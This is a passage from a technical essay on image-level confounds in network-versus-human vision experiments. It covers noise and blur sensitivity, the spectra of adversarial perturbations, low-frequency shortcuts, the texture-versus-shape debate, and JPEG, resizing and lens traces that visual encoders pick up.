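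The fourteen participants worked online, presumably at whatever distance suited them, and distance affects how fine a grating looks. This probably didn't matter much, because they differed very little from one another. How noise affects a network is a more serious question.

### What sensitivity to noise measures

Noise in a masking experiment can hurt performance by hiding useful information, which is the usual interpretation, or because the observer has never seen such noise before. Most networks learn from fairly clean photographs. Noise adds small false edges everywhere, and early filters respond strongly to them, so later layers receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training. A network could therefore fail even if the masked band contained no information useful to it.

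Yin and colleagues trained one ImageNet network in the ordinary way and another on pictures with random noise added. On noisy test pictures, accuracy rose from 44.9% for the ordinary network to 69.6% for the noise-trained one, while on clean pictures it fell only from 76.2% to 74.3%. Since the photographs contained the same information for both networks, much of the ordinary network's trouble with noise was avoidable. Sensitivity to noise in a frequency band therefore can't simply measure how much that band contributes to recognition.

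Noise training may instead have worked by teaching the network to stop using fine detail, which is how the researchers interpret it. In that case the network should also cope better with blur, which removes fine detail. Its accuracy did rise, but only from 50.2% to 52.9% on pictures blurred as if by a badly focused lens, compared with a rise from 41.9% to 52.2% on pictures that looked as if seen through frosted glass. Both explanations seem partly right, but we can't divide the effect between them because noise and blur have no common scale of strength.

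Blurring has a similar problem, since a network trained on sharp pictures may have seen few blurred ones. Subramanian and colleagues note that masking a frequency band gives different results from deleting it, even in people.

This ambiguity is only a limited problem for a contrast design, because a confound needs a unit that responds to the property (a nonzero b in the equation of the first section), whether or not the response helps the network recognise anything. If noise between 56 and 112 cycles per image changes a network's answers, some of its units respond to something in that range. Those units may not respond to ordinary detail there, because the frequency components of noise have random phases, while those of a sharp edge have aligned phases, and a unit may respond to one and not the other.

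### Reading frequencies from adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is the small change that turns a picture into an adversarial example. The attacker may change each pixel only slightly, so the best strategy is to make the changes to which the network is most sensitive. Researchers can therefore take the Fourier transform of many successful perturbations and see which frequencies dominate. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measure sensitivity more directly. They calculate how much the network's error would change with a tiny change in each pixel, then take the Fourier transform of the result. The dominant frequencies depend on the training data, the training method and the architecture.

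An adversarial perturbation shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to, and these may not be the ones that contribute most to its output on photographs. Suppose a simple network adds up the strengths of two gratings, with a weight of 1 for the one at 4 cycles per image and a weight of 8 for the one at 64. A perturbation of limited size will be almost entirely at 64 cycles, because each unit of change there moves the output eight times as far. But in photographs, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency. If a photograph has an amplitude of 100 at 4 cycles, it has about 6.25 at 64. The coarse grating then adds 100 to the output and the fine one adds 6.25 × 8 = 50, so the coarse grating contributes twice as much even though the perturbation is mostly at 64 cycles.

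In the earlier equation, the perturbation gives evidence about b, but the harm depends on b·ΔL. A network can be very sensitive to fine detail and still give nearly the same average response to two sets of pictures if their fine detail hardly differs.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied this probe to 18-layer networks that classify images into 50 ImageNet categories. While learning to classify, some of the networks were also trained to make the responses in their second-to-last layer resemble brain recordings from people who had looked at the same images. Such networks resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones, and the study tested whether this is because they rely on frequencies closer to those people use.

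In all the networks, the perturbations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the highest. Networks tended to be more robust when a larger share of that power was in the human band, from 28 to 56 cycles per image. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for the finest octave, from 56 to 112, so networks with a larger share of power in that octave tended to be less robust.

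To test whether the frequencies caused the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to rely on chosen bands. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the phases outside the band and left those inside it mostly intact, so that only the band still showed recognisable structure. The perturbations of these networks confirmed that their reliance had shifted as planned. But the networks trained to rely on the human band became less robust, and the drop was larger when 50% of the pictures were altered than when 30% were. Training networks to rely on the lowest frequencies improved robustness slightly or not at all. Networks trained to rely on both bands were also less robust than ordinary ones.

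Most of the steered networks also did not become more similar to the brain when the researchers compared their responses to 1,000 pictures with one person's brain activity. This experiment makes it look unpromising to choose a network that uses human frequencies so that controls designed for human vision will work for it, since a network can rely more on the human band and still use it differently from people.

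The probe has two weaknesses. First, Yin and colleagues warn that a perturbation's spectrum depends on how the attacker constructs it. Shao and colleagues addressed much of this concern by repeating their analysis of the brain-guided networks with another attack and different limits on the change, which gave very similar profiles. Second, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that exploit real patterns in the data, as in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, from those that exploit only a blind spot in one particular set of weights. Frequencies that appear only in the latter kind might have no effect in ordinary photographs.

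### Shortcuts at low frequencies

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found shortcuts in low spatial frequencies, which carry the coarse structure of an image. Early experiments had suggested looking for the difference between networks and people in the finest detail. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task was meant to teach. The study used pictures whose categories differ in a fine repeated pattern rather than an outline, including slices of bowel tissue, fabrics, and surfaces such as grass and leaves.

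They split each picture into frequency components with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. They trained an ordinary 50-layer network, removed one component at a time from the test pictures, and recorded how far accuracy fell. Most of the accuracy depended on a handful of the lowest components. Then they removed some of these components from both the training and test pictures and trained a new network from scratch. Accuracy on new pictures of the same kind rose by as much as 10%. For the bowel tissue, it rose from 84% to 88%.

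Şirin and colleagues use earlier theoretical work on simple cues to explain the surprising result that a network does better with less information. If a simple cue always points the same way for a given label, every training picture pushes its weight in the same direction, and the weight grows quickly. The pushes from a more complicated cue partly cancel, so its weight grows slowly even if the cue is more informative. By the time the complicated cue could help, the network already relies on the simple one.

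The objection about unfamiliar pictures applies less to this evidence than to most. A network trained on complete pictures may well do worse when one component is missing at test. But the second network was trained on pictures without those components, so unfamiliarity can't explain its higher accuracy.

The lowest component of this transform is the average value of each colour channel over the whole picture. For the ground surfaces, it contributed 28% of accuracy at a width of 224 pixels and 47% when the pictures were shrunk to 56 pixels. The next few components are slow changes from one side of the picture to the other, which Şirin and colleagues attribute to shading and camera effects. So part of this shortcut is a property that vision scientists have always controlled, at least in grey pictures. Skipping the brightness match on the grounds that networks rely on texture would be a mistake.

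The result doesn't hold everywhere. In CIFAR-10, removing low components raised accuracy by only 0.6%, little more than the variation between training runs. For galaxies and satellite pictures, it lowered accuracy by about 1%. The gains were larger, 4% in one case and 8% in another, when networks trained on photographs of animals, flowers and other things against four kinds of background were tested on a fifth kind. Faces and houses also tend to come with different backgrounds, so this test is closer to a contrast design than the fabrics are.

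### Large encoders

The large pretrained encoders that many researchers now use differ in how much they rely on the lowest components. Şirin and colleagues tested three on the ground surfaces with linear probes. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, relied heavily on these components. The first four contributed 14%, 8%, 15% and 11% of accuracy, and accuracy dropped sharply without them. DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, relied on the lowest components less, and removing them raised its accuracy by up to 1.5%. Its larger successor, DINOv3, relied on them only slightly, and its accuracy stayed level when the first few were removed.

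CLIP's reliance on these frequencies does not meet the researchers' definition of a shortcut, which requires accuracy to improve when they are removed. The encoder was also frozen, so it could not adapt to the altered pictures. But another method gives a similar ranking. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test on pictures that kept only frequencies of 32 cycles per image and above. A linear probe was trained on 16 pictures per category, filtered in the same way. On average across 11 collections, DINOv3 kept 65% of its normal accuracy, DINOv2 60%, SigLIP (another encoder trained with text) 54%, and CLIP 49%.

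Most of the human band lies above 32 cycles per image, so the filtered pictures still contained frequencies that people rely on. These figures therefore do not prove that large encoders use detail invisible to people. Isolating the frequencies people do not use would require a cut at 56 cycles per image or higher.

An encoder may handle frequency similarly from one set of pictures to another. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) measured the frequencies in the internal representations of CLIP, DINOv2 and a third encoder, layer by layer, on six benchmarks that ranged from textures to printed text. Each encoder had its own profile, which hardly changed between benchmarks. These are frequencies across the grid of patches inside the network, which needn't correspond to those in the picture. If sensitivity to the picture's frequencies were equally stable, though, an experimenter could measure it once per encoder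 instead of once per experiment.

### What a match in one band, or on average, would miss

All these studies compare pictures with altered versions of themselves, or one network with another. None measured whether the faces and houses in an actual contrast design differ at these frequencies. Whether they differ is step 4 of the argument, and checking it requires only a Fourier transform.

An experimenter who compared the face and house sets only between 28 and 56 cycles per image would have covered the human channel and little else. The faces could still be sharper than the houses above 56 cycles, or have smoother backgrounds below 28, and most of the 76 networks would probably be sensitive to at least one of these differences. The full spectrum match in SHINE avoids this problem because it equates all the frequencies it can represent, whether people use them or not. Evidence that networks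 have wide channels is therefore a reason to use the full match rather than match only brightness and contrast, check a few bands, or accept a leftover error at fine scales because no viewer would notice.

Matching the average spectrum has the same weakness as matching average brightness. If half the faces are very sharp and half are blurred, while all the houses are in between, a unit that responds only to very sharp pictures will still respond more to the faces.

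Networks are also sensitive to phase, which can differ even when the amplitudes match perfectly. Yin and colleagues produced artificial noise with the same average amplitude at each frequency as the change fog makes to a picture. Training on this noise lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%, although it should have helped if only amplitudes mattered. In the experiment of Shao and colleagues, the altered training pictures kept the amplitudes of the originals, so specMatch would have made almost no correction between a picture and its altered version. Yet training on these pictures changed which frequencies the networks relied on.

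Phase also matters at low spatial frequencies. If most of the house images have bright sky at the top and most of the face images have dark hair there, matching their amplitude spectra will not remove that difference, and a network that relies on the lowest frequencies can use it to tell houses from faces.

Şirin and colleagues found that the shortcut still worked when they removed the low spatial frequencies from brightness alone or from colour alone. SHINIER matches only luminance by default, so it would leave gradual changes in colour across the image largely intact.

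## Is texture a low-level property for a network?

If we cut a photograph of a pebble beach into small squares and shuffle them, the result still looks like pebbles. A face shuffled the same way no longer looks like a face, but we can still see skin and hair. Texture consists of the image statistics that stay the same when small regions change places. A program can calculate them without recognising a beach or a face, so texture meets the definition of a low-level statistic. Whether an experimenter has to control it depends on how strongly the observer responds to it, and researchers have argued about this for networks since 2018.

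The definition doesn't specify how small the regions are, and a good part of the dispute depends on that choice. An eye gets cut up and counts as shape if the squares are 10 pixels wide, but it may stay whole and count as texture if they are 80 pixels wide.

### Two ways to write texture down

Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) described texture with a bank of filters, each of which picks out detail of one size and orientation. They measured whether a strong filter output tends to have strong neighbours, whether fine detail is strong where coarse detail is strong, and how the phases of neighbouring scales line up. Together with simple pixel statistics such as the mean and skew, these measurements come to about 700 numbers per picture. To make a new sample of the texture, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the noise until its numbers equal those of the original.

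Two images can have the same amplitude spectrum but differ in whether coarse and fine detail occur in the same places. They occur together at the edge of a pebble, because a sharp edge contains detail at every scale, but independently in noise with the same spectrum.

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, tested whether this matters to a network. They showed AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, 225 synthetic textures of this kind and 225 noise images with the same spectra. For each unit they computed an index:

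M = (response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)

The average index was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. A unit with an index of 0.18 responds about 1.4 times as strongly to the textures as to the noise. When the researchers gave the second layer random weights, its index fell to 0.05, so most of the sensitivity came from training.

This experiment is closer to a contrast design than most of the evidence on texture, because it measured unit responses rather than the network's final answers, and the network had not been trained to tell textures from noise. Some of the difference may still come from the distribution of pixel values, which changes when the phases are randomised. SHINE's histogram matching would have removed that part.

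Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) took their filters from a trained network instead. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a feature map, which is the set of its responses at all positions. If F_ik is the response of filter i at position k, the Gram matrix has the entries

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

Suppose a filter for vertical edges responds 1, 1, 0, 0 at four positions. If a filter for horizontal edges also responds 1, 1, 0, 0, their entry is 2, because the edges meet at two positions, as in woven cloth. If it responds 0, 0, 1, 1, their entry is 0, because the edges never meet. The entry differs even though each filter's total response is the same in both cases. Because the formula sums over positions, the entry doesn't depend on where in the picture the edges meet.

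A matched spectrum doesn't fix the first layer's entire Gram matrix, because the layer has constants and rectifiers. Without them, every entry would depend only on pairs of pixels, and the spectrum would determine the whole matrix. In the earlier example, two mirror-image pictures had the same histogram and spectrum, but a simple unit responded to only one of them. That unit's diagonal entry in the Gram matrix, which is the sum of its squared responses, is 0 for one picture and 12,544 for the other.

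In deeper layers, each unit responds to a larger region of the image, so the Gram matrix can record that the image contains whole eyes or windows. Texture in this sense includes what most people would call shape.

### The skin of one thing and the outline of another

The dispute began with Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one photograph and imposes the Gram matrices of another, to build cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The set has 1,280 images in 16 categories. The score counts only answers that name one of the two categories in the picture:

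shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 96% and a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, scored 22%, according to the figures in Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

Brendel and Bethge (2019) then tested BagNets, networks that classify each small patch of a picture separately and average the scores over all positions, so they can't use relations between patches. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right category was among a BagNet's top five for about 88% of ImageNet pictures. (The network that nearly solved the closed-outline task of Funke and colleagues had the same limit on patch size.) A network therefore doesn't need to learn the overall shape of objects to do well on ImageNet, though ordinary networks may learn it anyway.

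Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) traced much of the bias toward texture to training. Changing the training data or the augmentation (random alterations to the training images, such as blurring) can shift this bias substantially. They also found that a network can contain shape information even when its final answers follow texture. An experimenter therefore can't infer what units in the middle of a network are sensitive to from the network's shape bias.

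Style transfer covers the whole picture, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background to white. All their models shifted towards shape as it faded, and ResNet-50, which began with an extremely strong texture bias, ended with a slight shape bias. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) found that masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did. The masking can't have taught the networks anything about shape, so the score partly measures how much texture the picture contains.

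### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

The most direct challenge came from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They made three criticisms of the cue-conflict images:

- The "texture" brings colour and pieces of outline with it. In one picture, a boat has the texture of a chair, and parts of the chair are visible.
- Because the texture also fills the background, a network that adds up local evidence gets more of it for the texture category.
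- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also argued that preference differs from reliance. An observer may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues but hardly need it in an ordinary photograph. They measured reliance with suppression tests, in which they removed one kind of cue and recorded how far accuracy fell.

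They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but preserves strong edges. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds in one of these versions, in greyscale or unaltered, and chose from a grid of category names without icons. The networks classified the same pictures. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept.

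| Observer | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the large gap between them must come from training. The pattern also depends on the type of image. Networks trained on satellite images performed much worse when the filter removed texture, while networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. Şirin and colleagues found that networks can also rely on the lowest frequencies in texture-driven datasets such as the satellite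 images.

### How well the suppression test holds up

The 80% in the texture column is not strong evidence, because the filter probably removed only part of the texture. Burgert and colleagues measured a nearly identical filter, 11 pixels across instead of 12, on 800 ImageNet pictures. It left 55% of the local variance and 49% of the high-frequency energy, their two measures of texture. The 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of their combined measure of shape. Since the shuffle removed most of the shape and the filter removed only about half of the texture, we would expect the shuffle to hurt performance more even if the network relied on both cues equally.

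Shuffling also creates false edges where pieces meet. To test for this, the researchers copied only the seams of the shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with the full shuffle. About half of the loss therefore occurred without any shuffling, although the seams also interrupt some real contours. With a 4 by 4 grid, the network kept 81% with the seams alone and 55% with the full shuffle. The seams explain too much of the loss to read the 28% as reliance on shape, though Burgert and colleagues are right that the seams don't explain all of it.

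The test would probably also give a misleading result for a BagNet, which cannot use the arrangement of its 33-pixel patches. A 6 by 6 shuffle cuts a picture into pieces 37 pixels wide, and only about one in forty of the possible patches avoids every seam. Nearly all the patches would therefore contain false edges, and the BagNet would probably lose accuracy. In the test, that loss would count as reliance on local shape.

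The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Such pictures may contain several cues that are each enough to classify them, so removing one has little effect. When they repeated the test on all of ImageNet, the average category kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The full set also requires finer distinctions, so we can't attribute the whole drop from 80% to 62% to the selection. The ranking held in 88% of the categories, but texture mattered considerably more than the original 80% suggests.

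### Replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture with simple filter outputs and computed how well these separate 16 categories:

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

damage = 1 − J for altered pictures / J for original pictures

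If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The researchers suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur and shape with a smooth warp, which leaves no seams. At equal damage, the blur reduced accuracy more than the warp did in all five convolutional networks, which reverses the earlier ranking.

The scale is better than none, but it has problems. Jiang and colleagues fitted it, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 pictures on which they then measured the damage. A fit that flexible can separate the original pictures partly by their incidental details, so J may fall with any change to a picture. Blur removes fine contours along with texture, so a network that relied on those contours would also do badly on blurred pictures. The blurred pictures in their pilot test scored 57% on their measure of how well brightness gradients still agree with the original.

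Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the original cue-conflict images. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time, so in many pictures the supposed texture cue isn't recognisable as anything. The researchers made new pictures from ten categories with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. The shape pictures are white contours on black, and the texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside the object. People correctly identified the shapes 99% of the time and the textures 87% of the time. A ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference.

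This agrees with Burgert and colleagues that the cue-conflict images exaggerate the bias, but Kim and colleagues don't endorse the suppression test either. In their check, it mostly failed to detect a stronger shape preference in networks whose training encourages one, though this assumes that the training worked as intended. No picture in the new set contains both cues, so the 0.49 compares how well a network classifies two kinds of picture. It doesn't mean that texture has little effect. On average, convolutional networks chose the right category from ImageNet's full list for 63% of the texture pictures and 46% of the shape pictures.

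Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the claim that CNNs are biased towards texture and attributes the bias to their architecture. Small networks learned to tell squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, so either cue was enough. When Kayyam swapped the textures (the conflict test), the networks followed the texture, and in the suppression test they did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Because both tests favoured texture, Kayyam argues that the methods don't really disagree. But the images were 28-pixel drawings with perfectly regular patterns, and the result shows which of two sufficient cues such networks pick up first. A purely architectural explanation is hard to reconcile with the two ResNet-50s in the table, or with the findings of Hermann and colleagues.

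Part of the disagreement is about words. Burgert and colleagues call a piece of contour 30 pixels long "local shape". The abstract of Kayyam's *Position* attributes most evidence for shape bias to reliance on local fragments, which does not show a grasp of overall shape. Both descriptions fit a network that responds to small pieces of objects and is less sensitive than people are to how those pieces fit together.

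### Encoders trained with language

Training with text seems to move networks towards shape. CLIP comes closest to people in the table above. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary encoders mostly followed texture on a small version of ImageNet with conflicting cues, while language-guided ones moved markedly towards shape.

Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, on the original cue-conflict images. When they had to pick a category, the models from 2023 and 2024 chose shape in 52.9% to 73.8% of cases. CLIP, which many of them use as their encoder, scored about 60%. Changing the wording of the prompt moved one model's score between 49% and 72%, so the same encoder output must have contained both cues, and the later stages determined which one the answer followed. A high shape bias in the full model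 therefore doesn't show that texture has little influence on units in the encoder.

*BareBones* (2026) ran a harsher test on 26 newer models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Qwen3-VL. It removed all colour and surface detail from the pictures and reported what it calls a "Texture Bias Cliff". Because these pictures lack colour, texture and inner contours all at once, we can't tell from a failure which of these the models needed.

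### Texforms as a stricter control

Long, Yu and Konkle (2018) developed a control for human brain research that matches much more than an image's spectrum. They measured texture statistics like those of Portilla and Simoncelli in many overlapping regions of pictures of animals and objects. For each picture, they then adjusted noise until it matched the picture's statistics in each region. The result, called a texform, has roughly the original's overall form and surface, but people generally can't tell what it shows. In brain scans, texforms still produced much of the large-scale division of visual cortex between animals and objects, and between big and small objects.

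So the usual controls miss texture for people too. The monkey recordings that Laskar and colleagues used for comparison support this, with an index near 0 in the first visual area and about 0.12 in the second. Networks may respond to texture more strongly than people do, but texture is not like the faint detail that only a network can use.

An experimenter could make a texform of every face and house and compute d' again. If a unit has a d' of 1.5 for the photographs and 1.3 for the texforms, most of its selectivity doesn't require a recognisable face. A drop to 0.1 would be harder to interpret, because the unit might depend on a recognisable face or the unfamiliar texforms might have disrupted the layers before it.

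Texforms also keep the rough layout of the original because the program matches each region separately. A high d' could therefore come from a round blob in the middle of the picture rather than from skin. The statistics used to make texforms come from research on biological vision, so the Gram matrices of the network under test may still differ between the face texforms and the house texforms, or between a texform and its original.

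### What the dispute changes for a contrast design

Most of these studies ask whether texture or shape has more influence on a network's final answer. Texture can be a confound even if shape has more influence. In the earlier equation, it needs only a nonzero b for the unit and a difference ΔL between the sets. Even critics of the texture bias provide evidence of a nonzero b, though for whole networks rather than single units. When Burgert and colleagues applied a filter that removed about half the texture, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%. Texture would therefore be worth checking even if they were right about everything else.

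None of these studies measured whether the second condition holds for the images used in an actual contrast design. It is plausible for faces and houses, since skin and brick have little in common.

The dispute does affect how large the problem is likely to be in a given network. CLIP lost only 5% in the same test, so texture is probably a smaller worry there than in a ResNet-50 with standard training. But the test measured final accuracy, and a single unit can depend on texture far more or far less than the whole network does. The AlexNet experiment is the only one here that measured units directly, and it compared textures with noise. To test a unit that seems to detect faces, someone would have to equate the textures of the faces and the houses and measure how much of the unit's d' remains. Even then, a fall in d' would be hard to interpret, because the look of skin may be part of what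 the unit detects.

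## Can networks detect how a picture was compressed, resized or photographed?

Pictures contain marks that people rarely notice, left by the software that compressed or resized them (processing traces) and by the camera that took them (acquisition traces). Many files also name the camera and its settings in a text label, but a network never receives the label. The traces are in the pixel values, so they remain if someone deletes the label or saves the picture in another format.

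### How JPEG compression changes a picture

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding detail that people barely see. A program does this in five steps:

1. It converts the red, green and blue of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values.
2. It usually lowers the resolution of the colour values, which is called chroma subsampling. The common setting 4:2:0 keeps one pair of colour values for every 2 by 2 pixels, while 4:4:4 keeps them all.
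3. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
4. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each block, which turns the 64 brightness values into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a uniform patch to the finest checkerboard. The colour values go through the same process.
5. It divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. This is quantisation, and it discards most of the detail.

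To display the picture, a program multiplies the whole numbers by the step sizes and reverses the other steps. It can't undo the rounding:

restored coefficient = round(coefficient / step) × step

The quality setting controls the step sizes, which are larger for fine patterns than for coarse ones. One of the finer patterns has two and a half light-dark repetitions across the block, or 70 cycles per image in a picture saved at 224 pixels. In a widely used set of tables, the step size for this pattern is 20 at quality 75 and 4 at quality 95. Suppose its coefficient in a block is 27. At quality 75, 27 / 20 = 1.35 rounds to 1, and the restored coefficient is 20. At quality 95, 27 / 4 = 6.75 rounds to 7, and the restored coefficient is 28. A coefficient of 9 becomes 8 at quality 95 but 0 at quality 75, where the pattern disappears from the block.

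Compression therefore leaves several marks. The picture has less fine detail, and its colours may bleed slightly across edges. Since the program rounds each block separately, small jumps can appear every eight pixels. The coefficients also cluster around evenly spaced values. At quality 75, the one in the example is close to a multiple of 20 in every block, whatever the picture shows. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of 64 pixels, which an 8-by-8 filter can compute when it lines up with a block, so a network does not need to be very deep to measure such marks.

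### What resizing and sharpening leave behind

Most networks accept pictures of one size, so nearly every photograph has been resized at least once. The crudest way to halve a picture is to keep every second pixel. A row of fine stripes with the values 1, 0, 1, 0 then becomes 1, 1, or 0, 0 if we start one pixel later. Cloth with fine stripes that looks grey can therefore turn white or black, an error called aliasing. Good software first averages neighbouring pixels, which gives 0.5, 0.5.

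Enlarging a picture leaves a different mark. Enlarging the row 10, 20, 10 by inserting the average between each pair of neighbours gives 10, 15, 20, 15, 10. A filter that subtracts the average of a pixel's two neighbours from the pixel outputs 0 at both new pixels and 5 at the old one between them. In a photograph enlarged this way, the filter would output 0 at every second pixel along a row.

Sharpening exaggerates edges. A common method doubles every pixel value and subtracts a blurred copy of the picture. At an edge between pixel values of 100 and 200, a blur that averages three pixels gives 133 on the dark side and 167 on the bright side. The sharpened values are 67 and 233, so the edge gains a dark fringe and a bright one.

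Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured how much such choices matter to a network. They used a score called the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which researchers normally use to judge how closely artificial pictures resemble real ones. To compute it, they passed two sets of pictures through a classification network named Inception and compared the means and the spread of the embeddings:

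FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the numbers in the embeddings vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the two sets have the same μ and Σ, the score is 0.

Parmar and colleagues measured how much a network's embeddings of face photographs changed with the method used to shrink them from 1,024 to 299 pixels. They compared copies made with one good method against copies made with others. A second good method gave a difference score of 0.64. The default methods of two popular software libraries, which average over too few pixels, gave about 4.3, and keeping single pixels gave 7.4. Compression had a larger effect. Saving faces 256 pixels wide as JPEGs at quality 75 gave a score of about 21, although the researchers describe the copies as perceptually indistinguishable from the originals.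 A strong generator of artificial faces scored about 3, so by this measure compressing real faces changed the embeddings more than replacing them with artificial ones.

The content was identical in each comparison, so only the processing can explain the scores. This is direct evidence for step 3 of the argument, that networks respond to properties people barely use. But the score adds up changes over the whole embedding, so it doesn't measure how much any single unit's response changed.

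### The colour fringe of a lens

A simple lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, an error called chromatic aberration. In some cameras, this makes the green part of the picture a little smaller than the red and blue parts. Edges far from the centre then have a thin green fringe on one side and a magenta one on the other, and the direction of the fringes depends on where the edge was in the lens's field of view.

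Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, found this cue by accident. They trained a network to predict in which of eight directions one patch of a photograph lay from another. They hoped this would force the network to learn about objects, for example that wheels are below car doors. They left gaps between the patches and shifted them at random so that the network couldn't rely on lines running from one patch to the next. The network still treated some patches as similar because they came from the same part of the frame, whatever they showed.

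To test the explanation, they trained another network to predict where in a photograph a patch came from. It wasn't very accurate overall, but on the best tenth of the photographs its average error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Then they removed the difference between green and magenta from every pixel, so that a slightly green pixel with red 100, green 130 and blue 100 became a grey with 110 in each channel. The change is almost invisible, but it raised the error to 0.321.

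The rise shows that the network had used the colour difference. The remaining advantage over guessing could come from ordinary content, such as sky at the top, or from selecting the best tenth. Training rewarded the cue directly, as it did with Funke and colleagues' outlines, so an encoder trained for another purpose may not have learned it.

### A survey of 47 encoders

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders that had not been trained to detect such traces. Of these, 24 had learned from images paired with text (including versions of CLIP and SigLIP), 11 from category labels, and 12 from images alone, which is called self-supervised training (including DINOv2). The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained only linear probes on the embeddings.

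The tests for processing traces used ordinary photographs altered in known ways. JPEG compression had six settings, with qualities of 75, 85 and 95, each with and without chroma subsampling. The photographs also varied in sharpening (three strengths), size (original, half and double) and interpolation, the calculation of new pixel values during resizing (four methods). Random guessing would be right 17% of the time for JPEG, 33% for sharpening and for size, and 25% for interpolation.

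On ImageNet photographs, probes on some image-text encoders exceeded 80% accuracy for JPEG settings, sharpening and resizing. Some encoders trained on labels also did well, mostly those with the ConvNeXt architecture. The self-supervised encoders generally did worst. Interpolation was hardest to detect for every group, though the best encoders were well above chance.

The photographs had already been compressed and resized before the experiment, so the probes had to detect the new processing on top of the old, which makes their high scores more impressive. But some of the changes were visible. The strongest sharpening is likely to be obvious to a person, and doubling or halving a picture before the encoder resizes it again can change its blur.

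The camera that took a picture can't be changed afterwards, so to study acquisition traces, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs labelled with camera and settings. They put different photographers in the training and test sets. But people photograph different things with different cameras, so a probe could still guess the camera from the subject. The researchers therefore masked the centre of each picture. In the revised version of the paper, they cropped the pictures to the same size for all encoders before masking 95% of the area, which stopped the encoders from recognising what the pictures showed.

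If the mask is a centred square, only a frame about three pixels wide stays visible in a picture 224 pixels wide. Even with so much of the picture masked, every image-text encoder identified the camera manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. Some image-text encoders exceeded 30%, but no self-supervised encoder did.

This is good evidence that the embedding retains some information about the camera, but the frame still has colour and brightness. Manufacturers process colour differently, and some cameras may be used more often indoors, so part of the result could come from properties that vision scientists already control. The probes did better when less of the picture was masked, which suggests that content helps to identify the camera.

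### When the traces interfere with recognition

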